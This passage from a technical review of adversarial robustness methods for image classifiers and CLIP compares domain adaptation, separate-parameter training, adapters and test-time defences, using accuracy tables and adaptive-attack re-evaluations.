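Although the schedule did better on average, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy at 4/255 in 9 of the 30 combinations of network and dataset. On dog breeds, for example, the schedule lowered a Swin transformer's robust accuracy from 26.9% to 24.3% while raising its expected robustness from 44.2% to 48.5%. Expected robustness is a suitable measure for a mixture of natural and lightly perturbed inputs. The 24.3% is the relevant figure against an attacker who is free to use the whole budget, since that attacker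 has no reason to use less.

Increasing the attack budget gradually matters as much as starting late. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained the Swin network on cars without attacks for 12 epochs and then switched straight to 4/255, it ended with 1.9% natural accuracy, compared with 84.7% under the schedule. Switching after 5 epochs left 64.2%. A deployed classifier resembles the network just before the switch, because it has already learned its classes but has not been trained on attacks. A gradual increase might therefore reduce the early drop in natural accuracy that Bianchettin and colleagues saw on ImageNet, but neither group tested the schedule with unlabelled images.

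The schedule doesn't replace robust pre-training. On aircraft at 4/255, an ordinary ConvNeXt network with the schedule reached 78.4% natural and 38.0% robust accuracy, while an adversarially pretrained one with a fixed budget reached 78.3% and 62.0%. Switching the adversarially pretrained network to the schedule raised its natural accuracy to 80.2% but cut its robust accuracy to 49.7%.

### Starting from a robust source model

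If a model's supplier trains it adversarially before deployment, the engineer who adapts it can build on that robustness. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation without Source Data* (Agarwal, Paudel and colleagues, 2021) studies this case for image classification. It reports that robustness can transfer from the source model to the target domain, and that pseudo-labels from a non-robust model improve both natural and robust accuracy.

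Li, Zhou and Yang (2023), in *Robust Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Fundus Image Segmentation*, apply the same idea to photographs of the back of the eye. Here the model has to outline the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the optic cup, a hollow within it. Their method, PLPB, works as follows:

1. On labelled source images, train an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. Only the two models go to the new site.
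2. Use the ordinary model to mark the regions and their boundaries on unlabelled target images.
3. Discard uncertain pixels, and train the robust model for two epochs to reproduce the remaining marks and the boundaries, with a further term that lowers the entropy of its predictions.

The source set had 400 images, and the models adapted to images from two other collections, RIM-ONE-r3 and Drishti-GS. A third collection, REFUGE validation, was kept out of adaptation to serve as an unseen domain. The table gives Dice scores (twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas). The number after each slash is the score under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255.

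| Test images and region | Ordinary model only | Robust model only | Both (PLPB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RIM-ONE-r3, disc | 92.4 / 74.4% | 91.4 / 77.2% | 92.9 / 76.2% |
| RIM-ONE-r3, cup | 77.8 / 55.9% | 75.6 / 60.3% | 77.9 / 60.1% |
| Drishti-GS, disc | 96.0 / 92.1% | 95.7 / 95.6% | 96.5 / 95.3% |
| Drishti-GS, cup | 83.7 / 73.9% | 82.9 / 78.1% | 83.6 / 80.0% |
| REFUGE validation, disc | 91.5 / 88.5% | 91.9 / 91.1% | 92.5 / 91.4% |
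| REFUGE validation, cup | 79.8 / 46.5% | 80.4 / 72.3% | 80.3 / 71.1% |

On the two collections used for adaptation, the robust model on its own scores lower on natural images than the ordinary one. With pseudo-labels from the ordinary model, it slightly beats the ordinary model on natural images in three of the four rows, falls 0.1 points short in the fourth, and keeps most of its gain in accuracy under attack. In PLPB, as in TgRA, a non-robust model supplies the targets for the robust model. But PLPB's loss on the target domain includes no attacked images, so the robustness comes from adversarial training on labelled source data, which TgRA does not use.

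The test sets contain only 51 to 80 images, so differences of a point or less mean little. The REFUGE results for Tent are identical to those for another method, AdvEnt, which makes that baseline unusable. The researchers give no scores under attack for the source models before adaptation, so it is unclear whether the two epochs on target images raised or lowered the robust model's resistance to attack.

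## Separate parameters for natural and adversarial images

TgRA's student uses the same parameters for natural and attacked images. Several methods instead give each kind of image a few parameters of its own and share the rest of the network. If the two objectives conflict, training can then adjust the parameters for one kind of image without undoing progress on the other.

### Two sets of normalisation layers

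In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used this idea to raise natural accuracy rather than to defend a model. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized convolutional network, reached 78.2% on natural ImageNet images after adversarial training on attacked images alone, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. They suspected that natural and attacked images have different feature distributions, and that one set of batch-normalisation statistics cannot fit both.

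Suppose a feature has mean 0 on natural images, mean 2 on attacked ones, and variance 1 on both. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the feature has mean 1 and variance 2. After normalisation, its mean is −0.71 on the natural images and +0.71 on the attacked ones, so neither group has the zero mean that normalisation is meant to provide.

Their method, AdvProp, adds a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers:

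1. Take a batch of labelled natural images and attack the network while it uses the auxiliary layers.
2. Pass the natural batch through the main normalisation layers and the attacked batch through the auxiliary ones. All other layers are the same for both.
3. Add the two losses and update the network.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers.

The auxiliary layers add 0.5% to the parameter count of EfficientNet-B7, a large network. AdvProp raised the network's natural accuracy on ImageNet from 84.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult unaltered photographs, accuracy rose by 7.0 points to 44.7%, and mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell by 6.5 points to 52.9%. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points on ImageNet.

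AdvProp therefore helps with some domain shifts, but the model left after step 4 does not defend against adversarial attacks. Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks in a similar way and found that robust accuracy was about 0% when the networks used the parameters for natural images.

### Are separate statistics necessary?

Duplicating a batch-normalisation layer creates a second set of means and variances and a second trained scale γ and shift b. To find out which of these matters, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on natural ImageNet images and on images attacked with a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was above 34% with two complete sets of batch-normalisation layers, and about the same with shared statistics but separate scales and shifts. When everything was shared, the model lost its robust accuracy.

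The earlier example suggests why separate statistics are unnecessary. Separate scales and shifts can make up for sharing them. With a shared mean of 1 and variance of 2, a scale of √2 and a shift of 1 centre the natural features on 0 again, and the same scale with a shift of −1 does this for the attacked features.

Rebuffi and colleagues also tried layer and group normalisation, which compute statistics from one image at a time and so never mix natural and attacked images. Robust accuracy still collapsed when the two kinds of image shared scales and shifts, and it recovered when each kind had its own, so mixed statistics can't explain that collapse.

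Xie and Yuille's *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) had found that group normalisation worked as well as two sets of batch-normalisation layers. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to the earlier paper's weaker attack, which had to make the model predict one particular wrong class, while their attack accepted any wrong class.

Zhang (2024) also concludes in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* that separate scales and shifts matter more than separate statistics, and that the gap between natural and attacked images is not very large. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) supports the opposite view by showing that the stored means and variances of an ordinary network differ from those of an adversarially trained one. But those two networks also have different parameters, so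 their features might differ even on the same images.

### Two tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, called a token. It also adds a classification token, which is trained and belongs to no patch. In the version that Rebuffi and colleagues used, the output layer reads only the patch tokens, so the classification token can affect the answer only by changing them.

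They trained two classification tokens, one for natural and one for attacked images, with the loss

α · L( f(x; ψ, φ_nat), y ) + (1 − α) · max over δ of L( f(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv), y )

Here ψ stands for the shared parameters, φ_nat and φ_adv for the two tokens, and α for the weight on natural images. The network's clean mode uses φ_nat, and its robust mode uses φ_adv. The second token adds 768 parameters to the 86 million of ViT-B/16.

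The table compares this with duplicating other parts of the same network. All rows use α = 0.5, and the attack is 40-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| Duplicated part | Added parameters | Natural, clean mode | Natural, robust mode | Robust, robust mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer that turns patches into tokens | 591,000 | 83.51% | 77.68% | 50.69% |
| Position markers of the patches | 151,000 | 83.65% | 77.75% | 49.99% |
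| Scales and shifts of layer normalisation | 38,000 | 83.63% | 77.65% | 50.02% |
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56% | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Which part of the model has separate parameters makes almost no difference, although the largest part has 770 times as many parameters as the smallest. Ordinary training gave 82.64% natural accuracy. Adversarial training gave 76.88% natural and 56.19% robust accuracy. Training on both kinds of image without separate parameters gave 82.37% natural and 0% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why 768 separate parameters make such a difference.

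With α = 0.4, natural accuracy in clean mode rose to 83.76%, 1.12 points above ordinary training, and robust accuracy in robust mode was 52.19%. Under a stronger set of attacks that includes AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 49.55%, compared with 54.15% for plain adversarial training. With α = 0.1, natural accuracy was 82.38% and robust accuracy under PGD was 56.09%. This robust accuracy nearly matches that of adversarial training, and the natural accuracy is 5.5 points higher.

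These pairs can be misleading because no single mode reaches both figures. With α = 0.4, the network has 83.76% natural accuracy and 0.02% robust accuracy in clean mode, and 78.25% natural accuracy and 52.19% robust accuracy in robust mode.

### Mixing the two tokens

A weighted average of the two tokens gives a single classifier that behaves in between the two modes. Rebuffi and colleagues call it an adversarial model soup. The table shows mixtures for the network trained with α = 0.4, and its last two columns give natural accuracy. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, such as cartoons.

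| Share of the clean token | Natural, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 78.25% | 52.19% | 56.67% | 55.23% |
| 20% | 79.14% | 50.79% | 58.23% | 55.23% |
| 40% | 80.50% | 44.91% | 61.91% | 55.55% |
| 50% | 81.49% | 33.01% | 64.74% | 55.64% |
| 60% | 82.38% | 11.65% | 67.52% | 55.58% |
| 80% | 83.54% | 0.34% | 69.97% | 55.07% |
| 100% | 83.76% | 0.02% | 69.92% | 54.43% |

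Each step toward the clean token raises natural accuracy on ImageNet and lowers robust accuracy. Mixing therefore lets an operator choose a point on the trade-off but doesn't remove it. The robust accuracy lost for each point of natural accuracy gained varies widely. Raising the clean token's share from 0% to 20% lowers robust accuracy by 1.4 points and raises natural accuracy by 0.9, while going from 40% to 60% lowers robust accuracy by 33 points and raises natural accuracy by 1.9.

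Averaging the predictions of the two modes gives somewhat better combinations of natural and robust accuracy than averaging the tokens, but it requires passing every image through the network twice. Averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks fails. An average weighted 10% towards an ordinary network and 90% towards an adversarially trained one had a natural accuracy of 28.72% and a robust accuracy of 8.56%.

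Rebuffi and colleagues also propose choosing the mixture to suit a domain shift. Average natural accuracy over ImageNet and seven related test sets, most of them with a shift, was highest at 61.23%, with 90% of the clean token. But the clean token alone reached 61.18%, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training, so nearly all the gain came from training on both kinds of image.

With a 90% mixture, robust accuracy on ImageNet was 0.06%. An operator who tunes the mixture for natural accuracy on corrupted images would lose almost all protection against attack. The trade-off is much milder for ImageNet-R, where a 20% mixture comes within 0.4 points of the best natural accuracy. However, the attacks used ordinary ImageNet images, so robust accuracy on the shifted images could differ.

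### Who chooses the mode

Xie and Yuille point out that a deployed model has no label telling it whether an image is natural or attacked. For a model with two sets of normalisation layers, *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* prescribes one set for natural test images and the other for attacked ones. Combining the natural accuracy of the first set with the robust accuracy of the second assumes that the right set is always chosen.

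A detector could choose the mode for each image, but an attacker can target the detector too. Suppose the α = 0.4 network is paired with a hypothetical detector that sends 95% of natural images to clean mode and 90% of attacked images to robust mode, regardless of how hard they are to classify. Natural accuracy is then 83.5% and accuracy under attack is 47.0%. If the attacker also optimises each perturbation so that the detector classifies the image as natural, and 80% of attacked images reach clean mode, accuracy under attack falls to about 10%, because clean mode classifies almost none of them correctly.

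Detectors have a poor record against such attackers. Rebuffi and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten detection methods. Mistakenly sending a natural image to robust mode does much less harm than sending an adversarial image to clean mode, since robust mode still has 78.25% natural accuracy. An operator who expects attacks can avoid the detector by using robust mode or a fixed mixture for every image, and accept the resulting natural accuracy. Switching modes by hand when an attack seems likely leaves the model open to an attacker who waits for clean mode.

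Methods can also avoid the problem by separating parameters only during training. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) trains two sets of normalisation layers and uses only the set for attacked images at inference. The attacker then faces one fixed model, and the reported natural and adversarial accuracies are both measured on that model. TWINS and AutoLoRa also keep only one mode after training.

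### Two sets of statistics in TWINS

*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses two sets of normalisation statistics for a different reason. It starts from a network adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it against attacks on a new labelled dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning would replace the pre-training statistics, so TWINS keeps them in one of the sets because they may contain information that helps robustness.

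TWINS keeps two copies of the network with the same weights. The frozen copy normalises with the pre-training statistics, and the adaptive copy with those of the current batch. Training attacks the adaptive copy, splits the attacked batch in half, and minimises

Σ L( f_adaptive(x′), y ) + λ · Σ L( f_frozen(x′), y )

where the first sum covers one half of the batch and the second sum the other. Both copies see attacked images, so TWINS separates old statistics from new ones and not natural images from attacked ones. Only the adaptive copy remains after training.

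The table gives natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD adversarial training | 89.77 / 48.46% | 69.48 / 23.47% | 75.90 / 43.85% | 65.74 / 22.82% | 60.09 / 12.30% |
| The same with TWINS | 91.24 / 49.81% | 70.72 / 26.73% | 76.86 / 43.69% | 68.09 / 22.33% | 64.98 / 14.37% |
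| TRADES | 87.06 / 50.31% | 62.76 / 26.40% | 69.70 / 43.39% | 58.92 / 22.21% | 59.99 / 12.05% |
| The same with TWINS | 86.61 / 51.71% | 66.72 / 28.29% | 71.12 / 41.77% | 60.72 / 22.68% | 60.58 / 13.36% |

On average, adding TWINS to PGD training raises natural accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points, and adding it to TRADES raises them by 1.5 and 0.7 points. Both accuracies rise in six of the ten comparisons.

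When Liu and colleagues replaced the pre-training statistics in TWINS with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, results got worse but still beat plain adversarial training on some datasets. Part of the benefit therefore has little to do with preserving old information, and the researchers attribute it to the size of the updates. With ordinary batch normalisation, halving a layer's weights leaves its output unchanged but doubles the gradient, so gradients can grow during training without pointing in a better direction. Fixed statistics prevent this, and TWINS had larger gradients without more relative variation. Its robust accuracy also declined less late in training.

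### Low-rank adapters and AutoLoRa

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. A 512 × 512 matrix W has 262,144 parameters. A rank-8 adapter consists of a 512 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 512 matrix A, with 4,096 parameters each. The layer then uses W + BA. Training only A and B updates 8,192 parameters, about 3% of the number in W, but the adapter can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions. Training usually starts with B = 0, so the adapter initially changes nothing.

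Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, use such an adapter to keep the natural objective away from the main network. In ordinary robust fine-tuning, they measured very low similarity between the gradients of the natural and adversarial objectives, as the theory of conflicting gradients would suggest. Write f for the main network and f_BA for the same network with the adapter. Their loss is

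λ₁ · CE( f_BA(x), y ) + (1 − λ₁) · CE( f(x′), y ) + λ₂ · KL( f(x′), f_BA(x) )

1. The natural image passes through the network with the adapter. This loss updates the adapter but not the main network's feature layers.
2. The attacked image passes through the main network alone, and the second term trains that network to give the true label.
3. The KL term also trains the main network to match the adapter's prediction on the natural image, much as TgRA's student learns from its teacher.
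4. After training, AutoLoRa discards the adapter.

The separation is incomplete because natural and attacked images both update a shared last layer. The training weights, λ₁ for natural images and λ₂ for attacked images, depend on the adapter's natural accuracy on the training set. At 30% accuracy, λ₁ is 0.7 and λ₂ is 1.8. At 90%, λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 5.4, so training shifts toward attacked images once the adapter can give good targets.

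Xu and colleagues took networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on six labelled datasets, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 with a rank-8 adapter.

| Dataset | TRADES, all parameters shared | TWINS with TRADES | AutoLoRa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.51 / 47.52% | 85.27 / 47.89% | 84.20 / 48.95% |
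| CIFAR-100 | 58.55 / 24.07% | 63.03 / 25.45% | 62.10 / 27.48% |
| Textures | 47.86 / 20.37% | 49.07 / 20.87% | 48.72 / 21.91% |
| Dogs | 47.23 / 8.14% | 48.73 / 9.35% | 48.57 / 10.75% |
| Birds | 47.88 / 15.66% | 51.62 / 15.95% | 51.00 / 16.62% |
| Caltech-256 | 61.85 / 38.17% | 65.22 / 38.23% | 64.16 / 39.00% |

AutoLoRa improves both natural and robust accuracy over TRADES on every dataset. Compared with TWINS, it gains an average of 1.2 points of robust accuracy but loses 0.7 points of natural accuracy, so part of the robustness gain comes from trading away natural accuracy. With ResNet-50, AutoLoRa is again the most robust on all six datasets, but TWINS has higher natural accuracy on three of them. On dogs, AutoLoRa's natural accuracy is also 0.35 points below that of TRADES, although the paper lists the difference as a gain of 0.15.

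These gains may not come entirely from the separation. AutoLoRa also adds a cross-entropy term on attacked images and changes the loss weights during training. AutoLoRa's learning-rate schedule is an unlikely cause, because using it with TWINS barely changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and lowered it on textures. A clearer test would keep AutoLoRa's loss and schedules but send natural images through the main network.

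The adapter also depends on starting from a robust network. On the texture images, AutoLoRa reached 48.72% natural accuracy and 27.34% accuracy under ten-step PGD when it started from an adversarially trained network, but 26.54% and 9.63% when it started from an ordinary one.

### Adapters in 2025 and 2026

Recent work trains small modules to resist attacks while most of the model stays frozen. *Elytra* (2025) trains a rank-16 adapter on attacked images and treats it as a security patch for a vision transformer. An operator can remove the patch to restore the original model, because the model's own parameters never changed. An operator who keeps both versions in use must again choose which one to apply to each image.

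If the adapter is always on, the trade-off between natural and adversarial accuracy can persist. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains adapters on a few labelled images per class, in models that classify an image by comparing it with written class names. In one series of runs, adversarially training the adapters raised accuracy under PGD from about 8% to about 12%, but lowered natural accuracy from about 66% to between 55% and 61%.

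The position of the trainable parameters may also matter. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that changes to the deep layers of vision-language models correlate with lower natural accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found robustness mostly in the early layers of a convolutional network. These findings suggest placing the parameters for adversarial images early in the network, though the 2026 result is only a correlation and the two studies used different kinds of model.

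*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports both natural and adversarial accuracy under domain shift. Its method, ADAPT, trains prompts, which are small learned additions to a vision-language model's input. The table shows results for the model tuned on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack.

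| Test set | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 41.34% | 12.02% | 29% |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 34.24% | 8.92% | 26% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 18.56% | 8.22% | 44% |
| ImageNet-A | 4.21% | 0.36% | 9% |
| ImageNet-R | 38.65% | 13.87% | 36% |

On sketches, robust accuracy falls only because the model recognises fewer images even without an attack, and its correct answers are harder to overturn than on ImageNet. ADAPT improves only slightly on APT, an earlier method of tuning prompts against attacks, gaining 0.6 points of natural accuracy and 0.2 points of robust accuracy on average across the four shifted sets.

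### Separate parameters without labels

AdvProp, the two-token transformer, TWINS and AutoLoRa all train with true labels on one dataset at a time, so their results don't show that the separation persists when a model adapts to unlabelled images or to a sequence of domains. RobustDA uses adapters in that setting. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned their two-token network on five more datasets, where its average natural accuracy was 88.40%, compared with 87.35% for a network with ordinary pre-training. But they used labels and reported only natural accuracy.

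AutoLoRa needs labels in two of its three loss terms. With pseudo-labels instead, the adapter and the main network would both train on the same labeling errors, and the KL term would pass any further adapter errors to the main network.

With the two-token network, an engineer could adapt more cautiously by freezing all shared parameters and training only the clean token on unlabelled images from the new domain, for example by lowering prediction entropy as Tent does. Rebuffi and colleagues did not test this. The adaptation would not change robust mode, for better or worse. If the engineer also updated the shared scales and shifts, as Tent normally does, robust mode would change too, even though the update used no attacked images.

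## Test-time defences for vision-language models

An engineer can also freeze all of a network's parameters and defend it separately for each image. Most of the recent work on such defences uses the vision-language model CLIP.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained the two together on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its caption give similar lists of numbers, or features. Classification then takes four steps:

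1. Write a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and pass it through the text encoder to get the features t₁, t₂ and so on.
2. Pass the image through the image encoder to get its features f.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between f and each t. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Divide the similarities by a temperature T, usually 0.01, and turn them into probabilities: p_i = exp( cos(f, t_i)/T ) / Σ_j exp( cos(f, t_j)/T ).

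When the only classes are "cat" and "dog", CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95% if the image's similarity is 0.28 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog". A shift of a few hundredths in similarity is enough to reverse the answer. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tested CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder on 16 datasets. Natural accuracy averaged 61.51%, and robust accuracy was 0.09% under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. Adversarial fine-tuning with TeCoA raised robust accuracy to 10.03% but cut natural accuracy to 35.57%.

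CLIP's parameters don't store the list of classes, so a new task needs only new prompts. The text encoder receives a prompt as a series of vectors, which an engineer can tune for one image and then discard. The engineer can also change the image before it enters the image encoder, or the features f after they leave it.

### Tuning the prompts with TAPT

*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes prompts for both the image and text encoders. An image prompt adds extra tokens to the image encoder's input alongside the patches, so tuning it changes the image's features.

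1. Before deployment, tune one set of prompts on attacked ImageNet images and another on natural ones, using labels. For each set, store the mean and variance of the features at every layer.
2. For each test image, start from the adversarially tuned prompts. Make 63 random crops and flips, and keep the 10% of the 64 views with the lowest entropy.
3. Compute the loss H + α · L_adv + (1 − α) · L_clean. H is the entropy of the average prediction over these views, and the other two terms are the absolute distances from their feature statistics to the two stored sets.
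4. Update the prompts once, classify the image, and restore the original prompts.

With the default α of 0.5, the alignment terms pull a feature's mean back when it leaves the range between the two stored values, but exert no pull within it. For example, if the stored means for one feature are 1 and 3, the weighted distance is 1 whether the current mean is 1, 2 or 3.

The table gives average accuracy on 11 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255, for the version with separate image and text prompts. TAPT's figures are the baseline plus the reported gains.

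| Image encoder | Undefended CLIP | Fixed adversarial prompts | TAPT | Gain over fixed prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 17.2% | 53.8% | 36.6 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.1% | 11.0% | 49.0% | 38.0 points |

With ViT-B/16, TAPT's natural accuracy was also 10.4 points higher on average than that of the fixed adversarial prompts. On ImageNet, TAPT reached 65.8% and the fixed prompts reached 63.8%. The comparison leaves out undefended CLIP, so it doesn't show how much the defence lowers natural accuracy.

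Resetting the prompts was essential. When Wang and colleagues never reset them, robust accuracy on ImageNet was 0.48%, compared with 49.92% when they reset them after every image and 51.62% when they did so after every 32. On the other ten datasets, resetting after every 32 images instead of after every image lowered robust accuracy from 47.85% to 44.50%.

### Test-time counterattacks

TTC, a method by Xing and colleagues, perturbs the image a second time. It relies on what they call false stability, in which weak random noise changes the features of an attacked image less than those of a natural one.

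1. Add weak random noise to the image and measure how far its features move, relative to their length.
2. If they move by less than a threshold of 0.2, treat the image as attacked.
3. Search within 4/255 for the perturbation δ that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, using a few gradient steps. This moves the features away from where the attacker put them.
4. Classify the perturbed image.

The search needs no label but has no information about which direction leads back to the right class. With five steps, TTC raised average robust accuracy at 4/255 from 0.09% to 20.63% and lowered average natural accuracy by 5.52 points, from 61.51% to 55.99%. Natural accuracy fell by 25.69 points on ImageNet and 22.74 on a set of pet breeds, but rose by 10.65 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) also finds that the effect varies by dataset, with TTC lowering natural accuracy from 68.1%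 to 54.7% on ImageNet but raising it from 93.4% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10.

Natural ImageNet images move unusually little under weak noise, so TTC mistakes many of them for attacked ones. Raising the threshold catches more attacks but also more natural images, as these averages for a budget of 1/255 and two counterattack steps show:

| Threshold | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
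| 0.1 | 61.46% | 18.14% |
| 0.2 | 59.75% | 39.17% |
| 0.3 | 54.18% | 43.89% |
| 0.4 | 47.75% | 44.52% |

### Gating with stronger noise

A gate is a rule that applies a defence only to images that look attacked. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found that gates work better with stronger noise. As the noise grows, the pattern behind TTC reverses, and the features of attacked images move further than those of natural images. Their gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and measures how far the features move. If the distance is above 0.85, the gate applies the defence. Otherwise, plain CLIP classifies the original image.

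One evaluation used a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, on eight datasets under 100-step PGD attacks at 4/255. AOM, one of the defences in the table, averages the features of ten noisy copies of an image and moves the image's features toward that average and past it. R-TPT tunes the text prompt on augmented views of the image and gives less weight to views whose features look unreliable.

| Defence | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
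| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| TTC on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| TTC with its own gate | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| TTC with the strong-noise gate | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| AOM on every image | 55.2% | 73.9% |
| AOM with the strong-noise gate | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| R-TPT | 75.7% | 61.9% |
| R-TPT after gated TTC | 74.1% | 72.2% |

The new gate recovers 11.5 points of TTC's natural accuracy with almost no loss of robust accuracy, because it leaves 90% of natural images unchanged. Malik and colleagues chose the threshold on the same eight datasets, so the results may be slightly optimistic. The gate doesn't work on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, whose features move about equally far for natural and attacked images.

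*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses a combined score instead of drift alone. This raises natural accuracy on nearly every dataset but slightly lowers robust accuracy at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and above.

### Correcting the features with ATAC and AGC

TTC computes gradients for every image it counterattacks. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, need only a few extra passes through the image encoder:

1. Make five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and compute their features.
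2. For each copy, take the difference between its features and those of the original image. Average the five differences to get a direction d.
3. Compute the average cosine similarity between the differences and d. Attacked images tend to give differences that agree, because rotation and flipping weaken the perturbation in all the copies.
4. If that average exceeds 0.85, replace f with f + 7d and rescale it to length 1. Otherwise leave f alone.

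The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would move the features away from the copies, so the steps here follow the paper's stated aim of undoing the attack.

On 13 datasets with ViT-B/32, ATAC lowered natural accuracy from 62.57% to 60.20% and raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 0.11% to 80.94%. True robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, so the attack was not the strongest possible, and ATAC's true robust accuracy is at most 60.20%.

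An invented example shows how such a result can arise. An image's margin is its similarity to the true class minus its similarity to the closest wrong class. Suppose CLIP misclassifies a natural image with a margin of −0.01, and an attacker who maximises the loss on the true label pushes the margin to −0.08. If the copies average −0.06, the difference is 0.02, and adding seven times that to the attacked image's margin gives +0.06 before rescaling. Because the attack moved the features away from the true class, it revealed where that class lies, and the image is now classified correctly although it was misclassified before the attack.

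Su and Balogh tested this explanation on six datasets. ATAC's accuracy was 81.36% under ordinary PGD but 54.13% when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer, and 35.44% when it aimed for a particular wrong class. Neither change requires the attacker to know about the defence. Accuracy rose to 88.74% when they increased the budget to 127.5/255, which is enough to turn every image grey, so the attack was not using the larger budget well.

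*AGC* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) moves the features of every image toward the average of 32 views with randomly altered perspective. The length of the step depends on how far the original lies from the views and how well the views agree with one another. With typical agreement, an image close to its views moves about two thirds of the way to their average, while one far from them overshoots the average by about half the original distance. With ViT-B/16 on eight datasets, natural accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.7% and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 0.0% to 91.4%. Accuracy under attack again exceeded natural accuracy, here by 31 points, so the attack was far from the worst case.

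### Matching several views with RITA

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose RITA in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*. RITA uses optimal transport to compare 64 views of an image with four prompts per class. Optimal transport matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Here, the distance between a view and a prompt is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

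Suppose an image has two views and "cat" has two prompts. The first view's distances to the prompts are 0.70 and 0.80, and the second's are 0.85 and 0.70. The matching with the lowest total distance pairs each view with a different prompt and averages 0.70, while the average over all four pairs is 0.76. If every pair for "dog" has a distance of 0.74, the prediction is "cat" with matching but "dog" with plain averaging. RITA also stores features from confident views of earlier images, matches the new views to them, and adds the resulting distance to the one from the prompts.

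With ViT-B/16 on eight datasets, RITA reached 62.0% natural and 52.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.1% and 50.5% for R-TPT. The RITA paper gives the attack budget as 1 in its tables and 4 in its set-up section, presumably in units of 1/255. RITA's gain in natural accuracy over undefended CLIP is uncertain. The paper lists 53.2% for undefended CLIP, which would make the gain 8.8 points, but that row of its table closely matches the natural accuracies that Li and colleagues list for ResNet-50. They list 61.4% for ViT-B/16, which would make the gain 0.6 points.

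Most of RITA's robustness seems to come from using many views. Averaging predictions over the views, without optimal transport or stored features, gave 61.1% natural and 51.6% robust accuracy. Malik and colleagues found something similar for R-TPT, where a weighted average of the views gave 61.55% robust accuracy and prompt tuning added less than half a point.

### Attackers who know the defence

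Most of these results assume that the attacker computes perturbations on CLIP without the defence. Malik and colleagues call this realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what an operator has added. These results don't measure robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence, and the re-tests by Croce, Gowal and colleagues are a reason to expect a large drop in that case.

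TAPT's results under AutoAttack have the same limitation. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the fixed adversarial prompts that share vectors between the encoders fell from 61.7% under PGD to 53.2% under AutoAttack, while TAPT scored 81.0% under PGD and 81.5% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so the lack of extra damage to TAPT suggests that it targeted the model before the prompts changed. This fits Wang and colleagues' description of an attacker who perturbs images before inference.

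Su and Balogh attacked both ATAC and TTC with knowledge of each defence. One attack is designed to avoid triggering the correction. The other lets the correction happen and optimises the perturbation to still work afterwards. The table gives average robust accuracy on six datasets at 4/255.

| Attack | TTC | ATAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, defence unknown | 16.46% | 76.67% |
| Avoid the correction | 2.78% | 24.25% |
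| Survive the correction | 1.28% | 7.21% |

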